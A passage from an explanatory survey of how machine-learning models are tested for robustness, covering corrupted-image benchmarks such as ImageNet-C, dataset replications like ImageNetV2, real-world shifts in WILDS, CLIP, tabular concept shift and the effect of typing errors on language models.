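$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

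The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

### The results of 2019

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean images and had a much better mCE, but its relative mCE was slightly worse. This table's average error rates on corrupted images come from multiplying the published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
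| Average error on corrupted images | 78.9% | 61.0% |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Rise in error | 35.4 points | 37.1 points |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |
| Share of correct answers kept | 37% | 51% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy. That conclusion depends on their choice of measure, relative mCE. AlexNet classified only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose. The last row of the table divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, and by that measure ResNet-50 was clearly more robust than AlexNet. A model that guessed at random would also get a perfect relative mCE of zero, because it would do no worse on corrupted images. For deciding whether to use a model, the error rate on corrupted images is probably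 the most informative number, and 61% is much too high for most purposes.

Other networks in the same study improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a large network with a clean error of 21.0%, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images, 25.6% against 23.9%, but had a better mCE of 73.4. A developer who chose between those two by clean error would have picked ResNet-50, which performs worse on corrupted images.

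All these networks date from before 2018 and were trained only on clean photographs from ImageNet. Their scores are a historical baseline and a poor guide to the accuracy of vision models in 2026, which are often trained on far larger and more varied collections of images.

### Stability from one frame to the next

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, tests perturbations instead of heavy damage. Each photograph becomes the start of a sequence of more than 30 frames that change very gradually. In one kind of sequence the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time, and in others it tilts, brightens or changes size. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model changes its answer. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each,

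$$\text{FP} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of frames in sequence $i$ that get a different answer from the frame before. Frames with added noise don't follow from one another, so for those the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives a flip rate, and averaging over the ten kinds of perturbation gives the mean flip rate.

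Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer at 15.6% of steps as the picture changed size. Over 30 steps, that is between four and five changes of answer about the same object. When the picture slid sideways, ResNet-50 changed its answer at about 4.8% of one-pixel steps, which is 44% of AlexNet's rate of 11.0%. That is one or two changes in 30 steps.

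Stability and resistance to heavy damage don't always go together. VGG-19, an older design, had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). Stability matters for any system that processes a continuous scene. Suppose a car's software confirms an obstacle only after three detections in a row. A detector whose output keeps changing could delay the confirmation for many frames, even if it is right in most of them.

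### Driving sensors and medical images

Researchers have applied the same method to driving. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C artificially corrupt the camera images and lidar scans of two established driving datasets, and Robo3D corrupts lidar scans alone. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and it fails in different ways from a camera. Fog droplets reflect some pulses before they reach an object, which creates false points close to the car, and they weaken the pulses that return from farther away.

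The same damage to lidar data can affect near and distant objects very differently. A lidar sends pulses at roughly fixed angles, so the number of points that land on an object falls with the square of its distance. If a parked car returns 400 points at 20 metres, it returns about 25 at 80 metres. Damage that removes 80% of the points leaves 80 on the near car, which is probably enough to recognise it, and only five on the far one. At 30 metres per second, the driver or the software has less than three seconds to react to something 80 metres ahead. An average over all objects would hide this loss if most objects in the dataset were close.

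A system with several sensors can also fail when each sensor works perfectly. If the camera's picture arrives a tenth of a second after the lidar scan, the position of a vehicle crossing the road at 15 metres per second differs by 1.5 metres between the two. ImageNet-C doesn't test for this kind of error, because each of its inputs is a single picture.

Medical images need their own list of corruptions too, because some corruptions of photographs, such as snow, don't occur in X-rays. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, mention speckle noise as a common problem in both radar and medical imaging. Deciding how severe a corruption can be in a fair test is harder. A spot on the lung 4 millimetres wide covers about 50 pixels in an image with half-millimetre pixels. If a tester makes the pixels eight times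 as wide, the spot shrinks to a single pixel, although the image is still recognisable as a chest. The same pixelation would leave a large cat in a photograph recognisable. Testers can check whether details like the spot are still visible by asking radiologists to read the corrupted images as well.

Overall accuracy is a particularly poor measure here. An imaging model with the same sensitivity and specificity as the test in the general practice, 90% each, would also miss 5 of 50 ill people and give 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients. If noise makes the model less likely to report disease, its sensitivity might fall to 70% while its specificity rises to 92%. It would then miss 15 ill people and give 76 false alarms. Accuracy would rise from 90.0% to 90.9%, so the noise would seem harmless in a corruption test that reported only accuracy, even though missed cases had tripled.

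### People and networks on the same images

If people can name the object in a damaged picture and a network can't, the picture still contains enough information for a correct answer, and the fault is the network's. Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", but they didn't test people on ImageNet-C themselves. They cited two comparisons from 2017. Dodge and Karam found that people did better than networks on images with Gaussian noise and blur, even after the networks had trained on the same damage. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks also made different kinds of mistakes on noisy and distorted images.

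A later study by Geirhos and colleagues, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people almost always named the shape, while four classification algorithms tended to name the texture. Each picture contains both cues, so the experiment measures preference rather than accuracy. This preference could explain much of the trouble with corrupted images, because noise and blur destroy fine patterns such as fur well before they destroy the outline of a cat.

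A much larger comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* on 17 September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others kept only a texture, such as fur. A third version filled the picture with many small copies of objects, which preserved their inner detail but removed the usual overall shape. None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern across these conditions, and all of them did worse than people on the silhouettes.

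The design is good at separating cues that normally occur together, but it is less informative about ordinary camera faults. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, takes the result as a warning about partly hidden pedestrians and cars in fog. A silhouette is a fair model of someone standing in front of a low sun, but fog weakens the outline, which a silhouette keeps sharp, so a network could do badly on silhouettes and tolerably in fog, or the reverse.

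Voss also says that the weakness is structural and that more data or larger models would not remove it. A survey of existing networks can't establish this, because a weakness common to many designs could come from their training photographs if those were similar. Voss names different training data as a possible remedy, and there is some evidence that training matters. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that networks trained on noisy images matched human vision well on difficult pictures. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, report that convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, often fail on degraded images, but that training on such images brings them closer to people.

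*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scores models on how well they use the overall arrangement of an object's parts, and finds that this score also predicts how well they cope with noise. As a check, it includes BagNet, a network that uses only small patches of an image. BagNet did no better than chance, so the other models are unlikely to owe their scores to clues at the joins between patches.

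Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on recognising objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, starting with highly fragmented black-and-white pictures. To recognise an object in such a picture, a viewer has to join the broken pieces into an outline. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that this ability improves object recognition and makes it more robust to perturbations.

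A correlation across models leaves other explanations open, because a model that recognizes shape well may also be larger or have trained on more images. An experiment on a single network gives more direct evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50's mCE was 69.3, rather than 76.7, when it had also trained on repainted pictures, in which texture is a poor guide to the answer. But the repainted pictures also made the training data more varied, which could also explain the improvement.

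### Dose, severity and combined damage

Corruption experiments are useful mainly because they change only one thing. The clean and damaged copies show the same object in the same scene, so if a model gets only the clean copy right, the damage caused the error. Naturally shifted test sets, such as photographs taken on foggy days, are more realistic but don't allow this inference, because traffic, light and clothing also differ in fog.

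The mCE averages error rates over the severity levels, which hides how a network's performance changes as a corruption gets worse. Suppose the error rates of one network under fog, from mildest to thickest, are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and those of another are 10%, 10%, 40%, 95% and 95%. Both average 50%, so they have the same corruption error. But an operator could use the second network in light fog and switch it off in anything thicker, whereas the first is unreliable throughout. Unlike the average, the separate error rates would help to set the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is specified to work.

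The severity levels are somewhat arbitrary. Level 3 of fog has no natural relation to level 3 of blur, or to any visibility in metres. Laugros and colleagues tried to set the range by a rule, increasing each kind of damage from the point where a network's accuracy began to fall to the point where people found the picture visually disturbing. They tested a ResNet-18 that sorted pictures into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and divided its accuracy on damaged images by its accuracy on clean ones. It kept 81% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise and lost less than 3% under JPEG compression, so they dropped compression from their benchmark as harmless. On ImageNet-C, by the same measure, a ResNet-18 keeps only about 33% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise and 69% under JPEG compression. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, and some of its damage is severe.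 Saying that a model "is robust to noise" therefore means little without specifying the task and the amount of noise.

Real images can also have several kinds of damage at once. A picture from a car's camera at night may show noise from the low light, motion blur from the long exposure and rain on the lens. ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time, apart from a light JPEG compression of every image, and results for single corruptions don't determine the result for a combination. For the car that brakes at a score of 0.50, suppose that noise and blur each lower a clean score of 0.95 by 0.25. With either one alone, the score is 0.70 and the car brakes. If the two reductions add up, the score falls to 0.45 and the car doesn't brake.

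Operators also cannot infer from the average what error rate to expect. ResNet-50's 61% averages error rates that range from about 32% under changed brightness to 77% under impulse noise, and ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. A camera in a warehouse will encounter these corruptions in very different proportions from one on a snowplough.

### Training for the test

Developers who know which corruptions a benchmark contains can train for them, and a good score is then no longer evidence that a model can handle unexpected ones. The request not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions only partly prevents this. Laugros and colleagues note that the benchmark contains three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotation, sideways shift or partly covered object. ImageNet-P does include rotations and shifts, but only small ones. They also found that training on one kind of noise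 or blur helps with the others. A network trained with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, kept 99% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise. One trained with defocus blur kept 98% under frosted-glass blur, compared with 74% for a network without that training.

Seven of the 15 corruptions therefore partly repeat one another for a model that has trained on something similar. The rules of ImageNet-C allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise. If training with uniform noise halved ResNet-50's corruption errors for the three noises and changed nothing else, its mCE would fall from 76.7 to about 68.5. That is almost as good as the 68.2 of ResNeXt-50, whose advantage doesn't come from noise training, but ResNet-50 would have gained nothing in fog, snow or blur.

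How well such training carries over to other corruptions is still uncertain. Studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that training on one kind of blur wasn't enough to handle other kinds, and that training on specific corruptions didn't generalise. The five-class task may explain part of the disagreement, because telling a bird from a dog requires much less detail than telling two breeds of dog apart. To find out how a model handles unfamiliar damage, a buyer needs a test with corruptions that the model's developers didn't know about.

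Researchers often use a measure of robustness as a target without settling how it should guide development. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers that measured some property besides ordinary task performance, such as robustness or fairness. Sixty-two of them also tried to improve the measure, and 48 examined how the attempt affected other measures. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the results. Roth and colleagues describe the risk that a system improves on the chosen measure while getting worse at its main task or at something nobody measured. For example, a model could score well on a benchmark's artificial fog because it has learned patterns specific to the generated images, but still fail on a real foggy road.

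## Tests on data collected in other places and times

Artificial corruption leaves out most of the differences between real settings, such as camera angle or the dyes a laboratory uses. Researchers measure the effect of these differences by collecting new data and testing existing models on it. The drawback is that many things usually change at once, as in photographs taken on foggy days.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

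In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated, as closely as they could, the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation photographs years earlier. They took candidate pictures from the same source, the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class, such as "goldfish".

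At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images of each class, then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution. These 10,000 new images are called ImageNetV2.

Every model tested was less accurate on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the most accurate model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error can't explain these drops, because with 10,000 images it is at most about one point.

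Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. If their choices had merely suited those particular pictures, newer models should have gained little on new ones. But the results followed a line with a slope above 1:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old pictures came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, although they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

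They also built two other test sets from the same pool of candidates, using stricter rules for selection frequency. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
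| Ten most-selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet the choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

### Whether image selection explains the fall

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching went wrong because ten workers give only a rough estimate of selection frequency. Suppose that 90% of all workers would select a clear picture and 60% would select a doubtful one, and that 80% of the original images are clear but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are, because nobody has filtered them yet. If eight of ten workers select a picture, the chance that it is clear is about 86% if it comes from the original set, but only 41% if it comes from the candidates. Matching pictures by score would therefore often pair clear originals with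 doubtful candidates.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set was less clear than the old one after all. They estimated that correcting for this would shrink the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The corrected slope was 1.01, so there was no longer evidence that better models lose less accuracy.

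The figure of 3.6 depends on a statistical model of the true selection frequencies. A simpler correction left 5.7 points unexplained, and another left 4.6. But none of these corrections allows for differences between workers, some of whom select more pictures of every kind. Those differences could explain part of the remainder.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer a different explanation, that many images have more than one valid label. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but the standard score counts only one of these answers as correct. They found more than one valid label for about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, compared with 16% of the original ImageNet images. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 14 points under the standard score and by 0 to 11 points when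 any valid label counted as correct. Under the second method, 78 models lost less than one point.

Different teams relabelled the two sets, which weakens this evidence. If the team that relabelled ImageNetV2 accepted labels more readily, models would score higher on it for that reason alone. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite examined 1,000 images from each set and found that the shares with several valid labels were much closer, at 34.4% and 30.0%.

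Together, the corrections make ImageNetV2 poor evidence that models lose a tenth of their accuracy on equivalent new pictures, but they don't show that the models are robust. People classify the two sets about equally well, so the less clear pictures are harder mainly for the models. A developer also can't count on users to submit only pictures that nine workers in ten would recognise.

### New hospitals and new cameras

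In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in actual use. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as hospitals or users.

In the Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark, a model predicts whether small patches of lymph-node tissue from people with breast cancer contain tumour. The training patches come from some hospitals and the test patches from another. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, which changes the colours. A standard network was right on 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals but only 70.3% from the unfamiliar hospital, so its error rate more than quadrupled. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

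The dataset has 455,954 patches, but they come from 50 slides and five hospitals, and the 70.3% result is for a single hospital. Another hospital might have been easier or harder. The result also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

The other example, iWildCam2020-WILDS, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when an animal triggers them. The model must identify the species, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training data. Lighting, vegetation, camera angle and the species present all differ between sites, so covariate shift and label shift occur together.

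Koh and colleagues score this task by macro F1. For each species, precision is the share of the model's reports of that species that are right, and recall is the share of its photographs that the model finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model trained to identify species in photographs had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras, even though the training set covered more than 200 sites. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a species with 60% precision and 40% recall has an F1 of 48%. The macro average gives every species equal weight, so a rare antelope counts as much as a common deer.

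A lower score in a new place doesn't prove that the shift caused the loss, because the new cases may be harder. Koh and colleagues recommend training a second model partly on data from the new place and testing it on the same new cases. They did this for RxRx1-WILDS, a set of microscope images of cells from different batches of experiments. Accuracy was 35.9% on familiar batches and 29.9% on new ones, a gap of 6.0 points. A model trained on some images from the new batches scored 39.8% on them, so the shift had lowered accuracy by 9.9 points, not 6.0.

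The two main examples lack this check. This matters little for the cameras, because Koh and colleagues divided them between training and testing at random. For the tumour slides, some networks in a later study classified about 95% of the new hospital's patches correctly, which suggests that those patches aren't much harder.

WILDS can't show how often a change of place or time lowers a model's performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the drop was large. They left out several realistic shifts that made little difference, including one between locations in a dataset of driving scenes.

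### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of test sets, the points lay close to a straight line, as they had in Recht and colleagues' results.

The fit is best on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the area to its left. On this scale, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models that identified land use in satellite images from later years. Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not off it.

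Recht and colleagues had suggested how such a line could arise. Give each model a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty, and let the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If a model classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, its accuracy on the whole set is

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

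Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides gives a linear function of $s$. A harder test set has different values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but the same $s$ for each model, so the transformed scores on the two sets also lie on a line. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than the true cause. It suggests that the pattern should fail when the two test sets require different skills.

When models' scores on the original and new distributions follow a line, that line is far more informative than the theoretical bounds on target error, which allow almost any result. A developer who has tested a few dozen models on both distributions can use it to predict another model's score on the new distribution from its ordinary test score. But fitting the line requires labelled data from the new setting, and a line fitted for one hospital may not apply to the next.

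### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a higher score on shifted data may only reflect higher accuracy in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ the function that predicts the second from the first for ordinary models. The effective robustness of model $f$ is

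$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

They add a measure called relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a developer modifies a model $f$ to get $f'$:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

The line for ImageNetV2 can serve as $\beta$ in an example. A model with 80% accuracy on the original pictures should score $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2$, or 68.6%, on the new ones. Suppose it does, so its effective robustness is zero. After a change to its training method, it scores 75% on the original pictures and 65% on the new ones. The line now predicts about 63%, so effective robustness has risen to about 2 points. Relative robustness is $65 - 68.6$, or −3.6 points. The new version loses less accuracy under the shift, but it is the worse choice because it makes more mistakes on both sets of pictures.

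Taori and colleagues tested models on groups of neighbouring video frames and scored each model by its worst answer in each group. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of these tests, but for networks with the ResNet-50 design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods meant to improve robustness didn't help with natural shifts, and performance on artificially corrupted images was at best a weak predictor of performance on newly collected ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 percentage points of effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data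 beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicts. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million Google images scored −0.23.

### Where the line breaks

The most worrying exception is the tumour slides, where Miller and colleagues found that networks with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Models with similar scores on the ordinary test could therefore be useful or no better than guessing at the new hospital. Averaging each design's results over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

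How well the line fits also depends on the type of shift. For CIFAR-10 images with independent noise added to each pixel, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, the figure rose to 93%. This fits their theoretical model, in which a line appears if the shift scales all the variation in the data equally.

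The relation can also be negative. In the earlier example, a shortcut is right 95% of the time in training and 50% in use, while a sound feature stays at 80%. A model that follows the shortcut on a randomly chosen share $q$ of cases, and the sound feature on the rest, has an accuracy of $80 + 15q$ percent in training conditions and $80 - 30q$ percent in use. As $q$ rises, accuracy in use falls by two points for every point gained in training conditions.

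Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with better in-distribution scores tended to do worse after the shift. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores will never see this pattern, because they discard the models that do best after the shift. Published evidence that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance rise together may therefore overstate how general that relationship is.

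Mislabelled training data are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label noise combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to reverse the correlation. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something that sets that example apart, and irrelevant features make this possible. This may do little harm until those features change. Medical records seem especially vulnerable because they contain uncertain diagnoses and many incidental details.

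### Image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and captions collected from the web. It can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on the task's own examples, which is called zero-shot classification. OpenAI reported that CLIP did far better on sketches, artworks and unusual photographs than ImageNet classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

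CLIP's robustness advantage depends on the test. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and a reproduction of it, and found them only slightly above the usual line relating accuracy on the two test sets. ImageNet classifiers used without further training on CIFAR-10 were further above it. A model that has never trained on CIFAR-10 has not been fitted more closely to the original test set than to the reproduction, so part of CLIP's robustness may come from skipping that training rather than from training on captions.

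In the 2022 paper *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Alex Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. They separately varied the size and source of the training data, the use of language, and the training objective. The diversity of the training images explained most of the gain in robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

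Diverse training data might help by teaching a model general rules, or simply by including pictures like those in the test. In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues took a large web collection and removed the images most similar to the test sets, until the rest were no more similar to them than ImageNet's images are. They then trained CLIP on what remained. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches can't be the main reason diverse data help.

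Their 2025 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, applied a stricter filter that separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions, which suggests that a large part of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from having seen the same style before. The two results are compatible, since a model may not need a near-copy of a test sketch but still benefits from having seen many sketches. Sketches are therefore hardly out-of-distribution for CLIP, and a good score on them is little evidence of how it will perform in conditions that are rare on the web, such as the view from a damaged industrial camera.

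CounterAnimal, a dataset that Qizhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether models rely on the background to recognize an animal, a shortcut that web data may encourage. It groups photographs of each animal by background, such as polar bears on snow or on grass. CLIP models were much less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, while the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers dropped less. But Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that caused a CLIP model to fail, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage.

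Some of the tests that favour CLIP have the opposite bias. Taori and colleagues explain that ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified. A fair comparison needs pictures chosen without regard to the mistakes of any model being compared.

### Shift in tabular data

Most of this evidence concerns images, whose correct labels usually stay the same from place to place. This is less true of tables of records about people, which often omit something that affects the outcome. Two workers with the same age, schooling and occupation may earn very different amounts in California and Puerto Rico, so a model that predicts income from those columns is subject to concept shift.

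Jiashuo Liu and colleagues examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They separated the loss of accuracy into a part caused by changes in the inputs and a part caused by changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, known as concept shift. Concept shift was the main cause in most cases where accuracy fell substantially. Accuracy on the line, the linear relation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data, was also much less dependable under concept shift.

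Suppose a model errs on 20% of cases in one state and 32% in another. Weighting the first state's cases to match the second state's mix of ages and occupations raises the first state's error to 23%. The change in inputs then explains 3 of the 12 percentage points, and the other 9 come from people with the same recorded features having different outcomes in the two states. Importance weighting during training could at best remove some of the 3 points. To remove the other 9, the developer would need labelled cases from the second state, or a new column, such as local wages, that accounts for the difference.

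Accuracy can also differ between groups for reasons other than these two kinds of shift. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training separate models for the groups and places with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, so unfamiliar data wasn't the cause. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

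## Experiments that alter the text given to language models

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time and can answer questions, solve problems and follow written instructions. The text people give it often contains typing errors, stray spaces or badly copied tables. Researchers measure the effect of such faults by damaging questions that have known answers, much as they corrupt photographs, and comparing a model's accuracy on the clean and damaged versions. Typing errors lowered some models' accuracy by about one percentage point and others' by more than 25.

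### Typing errors and filler words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered questions in three ways. Keyboard noise replaces one letter of a word with a letter from a neighbouring key, so "explains" becomes "expkains". A swap reverses two adjacent letters, so "melted" becomes "meltde". Filler adds expressions such as "um" or "you know" without changing the existing words.

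The experiments used four freely downloadable models, released between 2024 and 2026, with seven to nine billion parameters each. The questions came from four benchmarks. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the four models, in percentage points, when 10% of the words were altered.

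| Benchmark | Filler | Keyboard noise | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.1 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| PIQA | 0.7 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| HellaSwag | −0.3 | 13.6 | 14.9 |
| GSM8K | 0.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 |

Filler did almost no harm. Zhu and colleagues describe multi-step arithmetic as the most vulnerable task. This is true for swaps and for heavier damage, but at this rate keyboard noise harmed performance on PIQA more. With keyboard noise in 30% of words, all four models scored between 45% and 51% on PIQA, which is no better than guessing because each question has two possible answers.

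OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 2026, was more accurate on clean text than any of these models, but typing errors lowered its accuracy too. It can answer immediately or first generate a long series of reasoning steps, called thinking. Typing errors in 10% of words lowered its average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 90.5% to 75.8% with thinking on, and from 90.8% to 81.5% with thinking off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the loss of accuracy worse, possibly because an early misreading carries through the later steps.

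The evidence that thinking amplifies the effect of typing errors is weak. GPT-5.4 answered only 100 questions per benchmark, so each average has a standard error of about 2 points, and the results differ between benchmarks. Keyboard noise lowered the HellaSwag score by 23 points with thinking and 6 without, but it lowered the PIQA score by 8 points with thinking and 16 without. It is much clearer that thinking didn't protect GPT-5.4 from typing errors.

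### How a misspelling changes the tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is often a single token. A misspelled word usually isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into shorter fragments. For example, "problem" might be one token and "porblem" three.

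The model then combines information from different tokens through a process called attention. Each position $i$ in the text gives every token $j$ that it can use a score $s_{ij}$, and the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

A word that splits into several tokens can get a larger share of the attention even if none of those tokens has an unusual score. If ten tokens have equal scores, each gets 10% of the attention. If a typing error splits one of them into three and the scores stay equal, the misspelled word gets 3/12 of the attention, or 25%, and each of the other tokens drops to about 8%.

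Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to damaged tokens. With keyboard noise in 10% of words, that share ranged from 7.7% in Llama-3.1-8B to 24.1% in Qwen3.5-9B. It often exceeded the damaged tokens' share of the text, so these tokens tended to have higher attention scores as well as being more numerous. In one arithmetic problem, keyboard noise raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the damaged tokens received 67% of the attention in the layers examined. Llama-3.1-8B answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14.

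However, the amount of diverted attention is a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but swaps lowered its accuracy by 27.8 points on GSM8K and only 8.2 on BoolQ.

Researchers can change a prompt's tokens without misspelling anything. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split correctly spelled prompts into unusual tokens, such as "prob" and "able" for "probable". The text is identical, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from the tokens. They studied OLMo-2 7B, an open model with copies available from many stages of training. As training went on, the usual and unusual versions of a prompt produced increasingly similar internal states in most layers, but the difference never disappeared. The finished model could still solve many programming tasks from unusually split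 prompts, though it failed more often than with the usual tokens.

Unusual tokens can therefore cause errors on their own. They may not explain all the harm from typing errors, because a misspelling also removes information. Jain and colleagues found that models that did better with the usual tokens generally did better with unusual ones, so this weakness may shrink somewhat as models improve.

### Tests of length, attention and content

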